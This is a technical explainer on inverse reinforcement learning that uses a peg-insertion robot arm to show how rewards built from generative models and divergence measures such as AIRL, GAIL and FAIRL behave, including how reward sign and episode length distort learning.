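# Rewards from Generative Models in Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and How They Fail Outside the Expert Data

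## Learning a reward from demonstrations with a generative model

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each thing an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes that function, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A generative model learns the distribution behind a set of examples, so it can produce new ones and, for some kinds of model, compute how probable a given one is. Several methods train a generative model on the expert's demonstrations and use its score for how expert-like a behaviour looks as the reward in reinforcement learning.

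Suppose an operator has steered a simulated robot arm through the task of pushing a peg into a hole fifty times. At each moment, the simulator logged the positions of the arm and the peg and the operator's motor command. The recordings took only an afternoon, but nobody has written a reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses peg insertion from camera images as its example of a simple task whose reward is hard to program. If the arm is rewarded for bringing the peg near the hole, it may learn to rest the peg on the rim. If it is rewarded only for full insertion and starts out moving at random, it may never receive a reward to learn from.

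### States, policies and occupancy

The state *s* is everything the simulator records about one moment, and the action *a* is the motor command. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

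The occupancy measure of a policy, written ρ, records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, again with later visits discounted. In the definition that Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use, it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values of ρ add up to one, so ρ is a probability distribution. A policy's expected return is the average of r(s, a) under its ρ, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward on states and actions, so an imitator can aim to match the expert's ρ without knowing the expert's reward.

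The expert distribution is the distribution of states, state-action pairs or transitions that the expert's behaviour produces. Its support is the set of behaviours to which it gives more than zero probability. For the arm, the support includes the various ways the operator approaches the hole, but not an arm folded up behind its own base. The recordings are only a sample, so they do not cover the whole support. Positions and motor commands are continuous, and any single exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Models of such data therefore use a density, whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region.

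### Copying the actions or practising for a reward

Behavioural cloning is the simplest use of the recordings. It trains a policy to predict the operator's command from the state. The method is offline, so the arm never has to move while the policy learns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward whose optimal policy imitates the expert within the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a simulator or a real arm to practise on.

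Mistakes compound in cloning. If the cloned arm drifts a centimetre to the left of every path the operator took, the training data hold no example of what to do there, so the next command is more likely to be wrong and the arm drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs for T steps itself. With ε at one in a thousand and 200 steps, that bound is 40 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.2 if errors did not compound. The bound grows with the square of T because the arm has T chances to leave the expert's path and each departure can spoil up to T later steps.

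Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This requires the expert to remain available during training. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action within a few steps, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T.

How quickly errors compound depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the clone's shortfall in return need not grow with the square of the horizon. They trained the clone with the logarithmic loss, which raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert and one policy shared across all time steps, the shortfall then grows only linearly with the horizon when every step carries reward, and does not grow at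 all when the total reward stays within a fixed range. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy. In contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in systems with continuous actions, even when the dynamics are stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the difference to how the milder results measure error. They require the clone to be close to the expert in an information-theoretic distance that treats two deterministic policies as entirely different even if their motor commands differ only slightly. The exponential result is the relevant one for the arm, which has continuous actions, but it is a worst case. In an experiment by Foster and colleagues on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot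 that also has continuous actions, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

A robot arm can also learn to correct drift by practising with a reward. When it has drifted a centimetre to the left, it can try many commands, find that some lead back to high-reward states, and make those commands more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the recovery, because the return credits each action with the rewards that follow it. This works only if the reward ranks the drifted positions sensibly, even though the operator never visited them.

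### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The demonstrations do not determine the reward, because the operator's behaviour is optimal under many different rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the operator's. A reward of one for the operator's usual action in each state and zero for any other action also fits. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised the set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal and suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the one that separates that policy most widely from worse ones. The demonstrations give no evidence that the expert's own reward has this property.

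Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect the best policy. Gleave and Toyer note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy, and neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Other differences do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that never occur in the demonstrations. These are a problem for an arm that is about to practise, because no recorded demonstration can rule them out.

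The reward is even harder to infer when the expert is perfectly consistent. If the operator always approaches from the left, we can infer from the recordings that the left is best, but not whether the right is slightly worse or disastrous. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this limitation for deterministic experts in general.

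### The maximum-entropy expert

A way to extract more from the same data is to assume that the expert is somewhat random, and random in a particular way. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each path ζ by its feature counts f(ζ), such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a drive, and took the reward of the path to be a weighted sum θ·f(ζ). Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond what the data require, and its form is

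P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated paths more probable. The gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the learner's, so training stops when the two match. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the learner's expected reward then equals the expert's, whatever the true weights are. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts a large family of imitation methods by whether they match averages of reward or of action-values, and derives performance bounds for each class.

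Because the maximum-entropy model assigns probability to whole paths, it gives equally good routes equal probability, which a model that chooses action by action may not. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, while a model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives 50 per cent to the route with its own first turn and 25 per cent to each of the others. They tested the maximum-entropy model on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 75.3 per cent for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The gain is modest, but the model also gives a probability for every route,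 which the margin-based method cannot.

In environments with chance events, maximising entropy over whole paths has a side effect: it favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because those too add entropy. The later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the expert's choices. It models the expert as someone who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising, with weight λ. The resulting policy is

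π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

where Q is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on optimally, V is the value of the state, and both include the bonus. Frequencies now carry information. If the operator approaches from the left three times as often as from the right, the left is better by λ times log 3, about 1.1λ. Occasional fumbles no longer contradict the model either, since every action has some probability.

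How far does this narrow the choice of reward? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the exact answer for finitely many states and actions. Every reward consistent with the policy has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and v is any function of the state at all. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In a world of 100 states with four actions each, the reward has 400 entries; the policy pins down 300 of them, and one free number per state remains. In the original environment the free numbers make no difference to the best policy. They can matter once the environment changes, for instance if someone fits the arm with a heavier gripper, because the expectation over s′ has the old dynamics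 built into it. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, would determine the reward up to a constant. Fifty recordings of one arm on one task provide neither. The formula also presumes that π is known in every state, while Lazzati and Metelli note that the demonstrated policy constrains the reward only through the states the expert can reach.

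Setting v to zero leaves λ times the log-probability of the action as the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the candidate rewards are exactly the scaled log-probabilities of the candidate policies, inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the same solutions as behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. So practice brings no advantage unless the reward contains something the cloned policy lacks, such as a simple dependence on the distance between peg and hole, or information about which states the expert visits as well as what the expert does in them. A generative model of states and actions together can supply this information about the expert.

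### What each kind of generative model learns

A training example *x* may be an action given a state, a state-action pair, a transition or a stretch of video. The model families below differ in what the network computes about *x*, and so in what we can use to build a reward.

An autoregressive model splits *x* into an ordered series of pieces and learns the probability of each piece given the ones before it. For the arm, the pieces could be the joint angles and motor commands, rounded to a grid. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of *x*, so the model gives an exact likelihood in a single pass. Language models work this way, with words or fragments of words as the pieces.

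A normalising flow learns an invertible map between simple random noise and the data. It scores a demonstration by running the map backwards to the noise point the demonstration came from, taking the density of the noise there, and correcting for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around that point. This gives an exact likelihood, but the network must be invertible and its stretching factor must be easy to compute. A continuous normalising flow replaces the single map with a velocity field that carries noise to data over time. Its likelihood is exact in theory, but Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing it requires solving a differential equation and tracking the stretching along the way, which is computationally demanding and unstable in high dimensions.

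An energy-based model learns one number for each *x*, the energy E(x), and assigns *x* the density exp(−E(x))/Z, so lower energy means higher density. Ziebart's distribution over paths is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative reward. The constant Z is a sum or integral over every possible *x* and usually can't be computed, so the model gives the log-density only up to an unknown constant. That constant cancels when two motions are compared, so the difference between their energies gives the exact log-ratio of their densities under the model.

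A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of noise to a demonstration, and the network learns to predict the added noise or, equivalently up to scaling, the direction in which the log-density of the noisy data rises fastest. To generate a motion, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually, typically over tens or hundreds of steps. This process doesn't directly give a likelihood, but a suitably weighted average of the prediction errors bounds it. A closer numerical estimate requires solving a differential equation, as with a continuous flow.

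A flow-matching model learns the velocity field of a continuous normalising flow by regression. Each training step draws a noise point x₀, a demonstration x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, mixes them into (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and trains the network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ at that point. Generating a sample requires solving the flow's differential equation, which training avoids, but Nahim and colleagues report that one to five evaluations of the network are often enough because the learned paths are nearly straight. As with any continuous flow, the likelihood can be computed, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

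### The loop

Whichever model a method uses, it trains the arm in the same way. It first fits the model to the fifty demonstrations. The arm then acts, and the method turns the model's score for that behaviour into a reward for each step. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of that reward, and the arm acts again. Some methods leave the model unchanged after the first fit, which gives a frozen reward. Others keep updating the model on the arm's current behaviour, which gives a retrained reward. Researchers usually test these methods on tasks that do have a written reward. They hide it from the agent and use its total, the true return, only to judge the result. After each update, the arm may reach states that none of the demonstrations contain, and the model scores those too.

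## From a distance between distributions to a reward for each step

Matching the expert's occupancy measure is enough to match its expected return, so one way to train the robot arm is to reduce a distance between its occupancy measure, ρ_agent, and the operator's, ρ_expert. But a distance gives one number for a whole policy, and reinforcement learning requires a reward for every step.

### The log-ratio reward

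The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the simplest case. It averages the log of the ratio between two densities:

KL(ρ_agent ‖ ρ_expert) = E[log ρ_agent(s, a) − log ρ_expert(s, a)]

The average runs over state-action pairs drawn from ρ_agent. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of log ρ_expert − log ρ_agent. Up to the factor 1 − γ, that average is an expected return, and the reward at each step is

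r(s, a) = log ρ_expert(s, a) − log ρ_agent(s, a)

This log-ratio reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the agent, and negative where the agent goes more often. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which estimates the log-ratio with a classifier, minimises this divergence.

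The second term of this reward changes whenever the policy does, whereas an ordinary reward stays the same while the agent learns. A small update that treats the current ratios as fixed still points in the right direction. A small change in behaviour affects the average reward in two ways: it moves visits from some state-action pairs to others, and it changes log ρ_agent at each pair. The second effect sums to zero because the total probability stays at one, so the update only needs to account for the first.

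A fixed set of ratios is unsuitable for large updates, because an agent that fully optimised it would seek out the places where the ratio was highest and stay there. The method has to keep re-estimating the ratio as the agent learns, so this is a retrained reward. Once the match is perfect, the log-ratio is zero everywhere the agent goes, and a second, untrained arm would learn very little from a reward saved at that point.

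Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that even a perfect match of the occupancy measure fixes only the average return, not its spread. Suppose an expert flips a coin at the start, then collects a reward of 1 on both of two steps or 0 on both. An agent that flips a new coin at each step has the same occupancy measure and the same average return of 1, but half of its runs return exactly 1, while the expert's runs always return 0 or 2. This difference matters if the operator was trading some average performance for fewer disasters.

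### What a likelihood reward leaves out

Averaging the two terms of the log-ratio separately gives

−KL(ρ_agent ‖ ρ_expert) = E[log ρ_expert(s, a)] + H(ρ_agent)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its visits. A generative model fitted once to the demonstrations can supply the first term. It's tempting to stop there, since the model can then stay frozen and nobody has to estimate the agent's own density. The result is a likelihood reward with no entropy term.

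Suppose an expert spends 50 per cent of its time in one state, 30 per cent in a second and 20 per cent in a third, and an agent can divide its time among them as it likes. The average log-likelihoods of two possible behaviours are

matching the expert: 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −1.03

staying in the first state: log 0.5 = −0.69

Staying put therefore scores higher than behaving like the expert on likelihood alone. Adding the entropy corrects the ranking. The matching agent's entropy of 1.03 brings its total to zero, while the agent that stays put has zero entropy and remains at −0.69. These totals are the negatives of the two KL divergences.

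The entropy term also needs the right weight. If its weight is w, the best agent visits each state in proportion to the expert's probability raised to the power 1/w. When w is one half, the shares become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent, which is still too concentrated on the first state.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already add a bonus for random actions, but this supplies only part of what is missing. The entropy of ρ_agent is the entropy of the states the agent visits plus the average entropy of its actions in each state, and the usual bonus covers only the actions. With that bonus at full weight, the agent maximises

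E[log ρ_expert(s)] − E[KL(π_agent(·|s) ‖ π_expert(·|s))]

The first term rewards time spent in the expert's most common states, and the second rewards copying the expert's actions. The agent will depart from those actions if that takes it to the common states often enough. If the operator usually pauses above the hole to line up the peg, the recorded positions are densest there, and the arm can raise its reward by hovering. Models that score each video frame given the earlier frames have a related problem.

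### Other distances and their rewards

AIRL computes neither density. It trains a discriminator D(s, a) to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the agent. With equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible discriminator is

D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_agent)

and log D − log(1 − D) is then exactly the log-ratio. The discriminator can be an ordinary neural network or one built from a diffusion or flow model. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate two operations here: estimating the ratio u = ρ_expert / ρ_agent, and converting u into a reward. The chosen distance determines the conversion.

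The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member averages a convex function f(u), with f(1) = 0, over the agent's visits. To estimate one from samples, a method trains a function T, often called a critic, to maximise

E_expert[T] − E_agent[f*(T)]

where f*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. This quantity never exceeds the divergence. As *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) sets out, it reaches the divergence when T = f′(u). The method f-MAX, by Ghasemipour and colleagues, gives the agent f*(T) as its reward. Substituting the best T yields

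r(u) = u f′(u) − f(u)

For f(u) = −log u, the reward is r(u) = log u − 1, which is the log-ratio reward minus a constant. Because f is convex, r(u) never falls as u rises, so the agent earns at least as much in places it visits too rarely as in places it visits too often.

The best-known adversarial method is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from the agent's and the expert's distributions to their average. The formula gives a reward of log(1 + u) minus a constant, and log(1 + u) equals −log(1 − D). Chirra and colleagues list −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues plot log D for GAIL. The first is positive and the second negative, which matters a great deal when episodes vary in length.

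The table leaves out additive constants. Its last column gives the reward at a point that the agent visits and the expert never does.

| Distance | Methods | Reward | Where the expert density is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | AIRL, f-MAX | log u | Minus infinity |
| Jensen–Shannon | GAIL | log(1 + u) = −log(1 − D) | Zero, its minimum |
| An unnamed f-divergence | GAIL variant | log(u / (1 + u)) = log D | Minus infinity |
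| Forward KL | FAIRL | −u log u | Zero, which is higher than wherever u exceeds 1 |
| Other f-divergences | f-MAX | u f′(u) − f(u) | −f(0), which may be finite or minus infinity |
| Wasserstein | PWIL, Noise-Guided Transport | Lower when the visit is costlier to move onto expert data | Finite, and dependent on distance from the data |
| Kernel distance | GMMIL | Average similarity to expert points minus average similarity to agent points | Finite, and negative if the point resembles only the agent's own visits |

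The infinities never occur in practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues clip their discriminator's estimate of the log-ratio to between −10 and 10, so the lowest reward an AIRL agent can receive is −10. The estimate also comes from a network trained on a finite sample, and it is not guaranteed to be low at a point unlike anything in that sample.

#### Two directions of the KL divergence

The AIRL objective is called the reverse KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, which averages log ρ_expert − log ρ_agent over the expert's visits. The forward KL becomes very large if the agent neglects something the expert does, and the reverse KL if the agent does something the expert never does. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues for the reverse KL when demonstrations contain several distinct ways to do a task. If the operator sometimes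 goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the arm needs to learn only one route, and an average of the two may run into the obstacle. The paper reports that GAIL and behavioural cloning often make this mistake.

For the forward KL, f(u) = u log u, and the formula above gives the reward r(u) = u. Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that the average of u over the agent's visits is always 1 and conclude that this reward gives the agent no training signal. They propose the reward −u log u instead and call the resulting method FAIRL. The average of this reward over the agent's visits equals minus the forward KL.

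An average can be correct while the individual rewards point the wrong way, as the three-state example shows. If the agent currently divides its time 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the ratios u are 0.625, 3 and 2, and the rewards are these:

| Reward | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| log u (AIRL) | −0.47 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| log(1 + u) (GAIL) | 0.49 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| log D (GAIL variant) | −0.96 | −0.29 | −0.41 |
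| −u log u (FAIRL) | 0.29 | −3.30 | −1.39 |
| log ρ_expert (likelihood only) | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |

The AIRL and GAIL rewards are lowest in the first state, where this agent already spends too much time. The FAIRL reward is highest there, so an update that held the rewards fixed would take the agent further from the expert. The discarded reward u would have worked better in this example. Its average can't change, but with the ratios held fixed, the agent earns 3 in the second state and only 0.625 in the first, so an update would move it toward the expert.

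Results for FAIRL are mixed. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that FAIRL matched or beat AIRL on most of their simulated-robot tests, though good settings were harder to find for FAIRL. Chirra and colleagues gave all methods the same settings, and FAIRL did poorly on both of their test suites. They suspect the cause is the exponential growth of FAIRL's reward, which is about −220,000 at a log-ratio of 10. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the reward's unusual shape more favourably, as making the policy cover the expert distribution from the outside inwards.

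Ghasemipour and colleagues also used their comparison to test why these methods beat behavioural cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL too, but only between the two policies' actions in the expert's states. With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cloning reached an average return of −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Because the gain is large with both directions of the KL, they attribute it to matching the states as well as the actions. They ran only three random seeds per method, but the gap is far larger than the variation between seeds. It does depend on their keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that this common practice makes imitation harder and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it receives the full demonstrations.

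The target distribution need not come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote short scripts that generated target positions for a simulated arm and an object, then trained the arm to match that distribution of states. The arm learned to push the object towards its goal, but much less well than when it was trained with the task's written reward. Such a target may be impossible to match exactly, in which case the divergence cannot fall to zero.

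#### Distances that use geometry

All f-divergences compare densities at the same point, so they ignore how far apart two points are. If the agent and the expert visit entirely separate regions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, whether the gap is a millimetre or a metre. A perfect discriminator then gives every agent visit a GAIL reward of zero, so the arm gets no indication of which way to move. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, cite this problem as a reason to use the Wasserstein distance.

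The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto the other, where effort is the amount of probability times the distance it travels. Halving a one-metre gap halves the Wasserstein distance, which can be calculated in primal or dual form. The primal form uses the transport plan that takes the least effort, and a method can turn each agent visit's share of that effort into a reward. PWIL (Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning) approximates this plan with an iterative procedure. The dual form, as *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) defines it, uses a function h whose average for the agent exceeds its average for the expert by as much as possible. The function must be 1-Lipschitz, so its values at two points can differ by no more than the distance between them. With −h as the reward, the reward at a position one centimetre from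 a demonstrated one can be lower by at most that distance.

Noise-Guided Transport obtains h by training one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and frozen. Training lowers the prediction error on expert data and raises it on agent data, under a limit on how fast the error can change with the input. The reward is exp(−h), which lies between 0 and 1. Blondé and colleagues report strong results from as few as 20 expert transitions, including on a simulated humanoid. The choice of distance still affects what the agent learns. A centimetre of sideways error may be harmless in open space but ruin an insertion at the rim, and a plain distance between positions treats both errors the same.

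Kernel distances also use geometry. Kim and Park's GMMIL (Generative Moment Matching Imitation Learning) is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities under a kernel k(x, y). The corresponding reward at a point x is

r(x) = E_expert[k(x, y)] − E_agent[k(x, y)]

up to a positive factor. With a bell-shaped kernel, similarity fades with distance. An arm far from every demonstration therefore gets almost nothing from the first average, and small movements towards the data barely change it. The width of the kernel determines how far the demonstrations can guide the arm.

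### When action likelihood is the task reward in another form

The three-state example used the probability of being in a state. The expert's probability of choosing an action, given the state, behaves differently. Under the maximum causal entropy model, with randomness weight λ, the expert satisfies

λ log π_expert(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage: how much better action *a* is than the value of the state. The action value Q is the immediate task reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

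λ log π_expert(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is r plus the discounted change in V. The change in V is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The scaled log-likelihood of the expert's action is therefore the task reward plus a shaping term.

Suppose the task gives a reward only for a finished insertion, λ and γ are both 1, and the arm can move forward to a state of value 9 or back to a state of value 7. Neither move brings any task reward. The value of the current state is log(e⁹ + e⁷) = 9.13, so moving forward has a log-probability of −0.13 and moving back −2.13. The expert therefore goes forward 88 per cent of the time. The log-probabilities differ by 2, exactly as the values of the next states do, so the shaping gives even an arm that looks only one step ahead a reason to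 go forward.

Over a complete run, the changes in potential cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, the sum of the scaled log-likelihoods equals the run's task return minus the best achievable value from its starting state, which is the same for every run that starts there. If outcomes involve chance, the equation gains a term for the luck of each transition, which averages zero. A single run may then have a high task return because of luck, without an unusually high action likelihood.

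The policy the agent learns from this reward depends on its entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight λ, the best policy is the expert's own, including its randomness. Without a bonus, the agent maximises the task return, so in the forward-or-back example it always goes forward and never makes the expert's occasional backward moves. Omitting the bonus therefore improves task performance here, whereas with state likelihoods it sends the agent to the most common state. The joint log-density log ρ_expert(s, a) is the sum log ρ_expert(s) + log π_expert(a|s), and only the second term has this interpretation.

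These results need several conditions:

- The expert must follow the maximum-entropy model, with randomness that reflects the values of actions. A hand tremor also spreads out the operator's commands, but it carries no information about the task.
- The learned model must give the true action probabilities, including in states that only the agent reaches.
- The agent must practise under the same dynamics and discount factor, because V includes both.
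- The potential must be zero when an episode ends. Otherwise, a leftover term can favour one ending over another.

With continuous actions, the reward also depends on the choice of units. A density per degree is a density per radian divided by 57.3, so switching from radians to degrees lowers the log-density by 4.05 for each joint. For an arm with six joints, this lowers the reward by 24.3 at every step, although nothing physical has changed. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the expert with an explicit reference policy μ(a|s), such as one that chooses uniformly among the allowed actions, and the advantage becomes λ log(π_expert/μ). The units then cancel, but the result depends on the choice of μ.

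Chen and colleagues start from a diffusion model of the expert's actions. The model gives the slope of log π_expert with respect to the action, and hence the slope of Q, but this determines Q only up to an unknown offset b(s) in each state. They estimate this offset before calculating the reward. If the same error b(s) remained in both Q and V, it would add b(s) − γ E[b(s′)] to the reward. This is shaping again, with −b as the potential, so it would leave the best policy unchanged under the conditions above. Errors that vary with the action, or that enter Q and V differently, can change the best policy.

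Papers also call a reward "shaped" when they mean only that it is dense, meaning the agent gets a useful reward at most steps and not just at the end. Potential-based shaping is much more restrictive because, without discounting, the shaping rewards must sum to zero along any path that returns to its starting state. The log-density of a state doesn't meet this condition, since the agent collects it again on every visit. A log-density reward can be dense and still change which behaviour is best, as it did in the three-state example.

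### Sign, scale and the length of an episode

Suppose a likelihood model gives every step of peg insertion a reward of −5. The operator needs 100 steps to finish, but the simulator also ends an episode if the arm drops the peg, which can happen after 10 steps. Finishing then earns −500 and dropping the peg earns −50, so the agent prefers to drop it. If a programmer adds 6 to every reward, each step earns 1, so finishing earns 100 and dropping the peg earns 10. The addition reverses the agent's preference, even though it doesn't change how individual steps compare, because the two episodes have different lengths.

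Discounting doesn't remove the effect. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about −48 and −317 before adding the constant, and about 10 and 63 after. If every episode had the same length, the constant would add the same amount to every return and make no difference.

Even the constant in the KL derivation can matter for this reason. The f-MAX formula gives a reward of log u − 1, while AIRL gives log u. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the two are equivalent when all episodes have the same fixed length or end with a constant probability at each step. Neither condition holds if the agent can end an episode by dropping the peg.

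The scale of the reward matters too once the agent receives an entropy bonus, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of the bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues had to search scales from 2 to 16 for AIRL and from 64 to 256 for FAIRL.

Discriminator rewards can have a fixed sign whatever the demonstrations contain. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for every step. Using log D instead penalises every step, because it is never positive. AIRL's log-ratio can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert. When rewards are negative, an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode than by learning to imitate.

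A small example from their paper shows how the positive version fails. There are two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while a looping agent returns once to the first state before finishing. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 to the move from the first state to the second, D = 2/3 to the final move and D = 0 to the backward move. The corresponding rewards, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the looping path. The expert's path would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were below about 0.02.

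A discriminator retrained on a perfect imitator would not solve the problem. It would give D = 1/2 to both of the expert's moves. If the backward move still received a reward of zero, the direct path would be worth 1.38 and the loop 2.05, so the next update would push the agent away from the behaviour it had just matched. The distance-matching argument fails here because it requires ρ to sum to one. When rewards after the end of an episode are implicitly set to zero, longer episodes have more total weight, so the agent can change the total by changing the episode's length.

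The reward's sign can also make a method look better than it is. On a task where staying upright is most of the challenge, an always-positive reward may produce good results even if the discriminator has learned little. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to attribute the agent's performance to the learned reward.

Chirra and colleagues found a pattern consistent with the effect of the reward's sign. Episodes always lasted 1,000 steps for their simulated robots but varied in length on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games, as did log D. They suggest that mostly negative rewards led agents to end their games early. The robot tasks and games also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episode length.

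The same paper used a language model to propose new conversions from log-ratio to reward, keeping those that brought trained agents closest to the expert. After 200 candidates, the search arrived at

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where ℓ = log u. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and it is almost zero when the agent's behaviour is clearly unlike the expert's. At ℓ = −2, for example, it is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.13. On the game used for the search, the new reward raised normalised return by 12.5 per cent over GAIL, and it also beat the older rewards on the unseen games. Since it corresponds to no valid f-divergence, there is no guarantee that it leads to a match. It is also positive at every step, and in games that reward survival this could account for part of its advantage over AIRL.

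Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, corrects the accounting. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Earlier methods implicitly gave this state a reward of zero. The new method adds the state to both the expert's and the agent's data, so the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other. The return from the last ordinary step, T, becomes

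R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_absorbing / (1 − γ)

The discriminator has an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all its other inputs are 0 in the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found it more stable to let the reinforcement learning algorithm learn the value of staying in the absorbing state forever than to calculate it with the formula.

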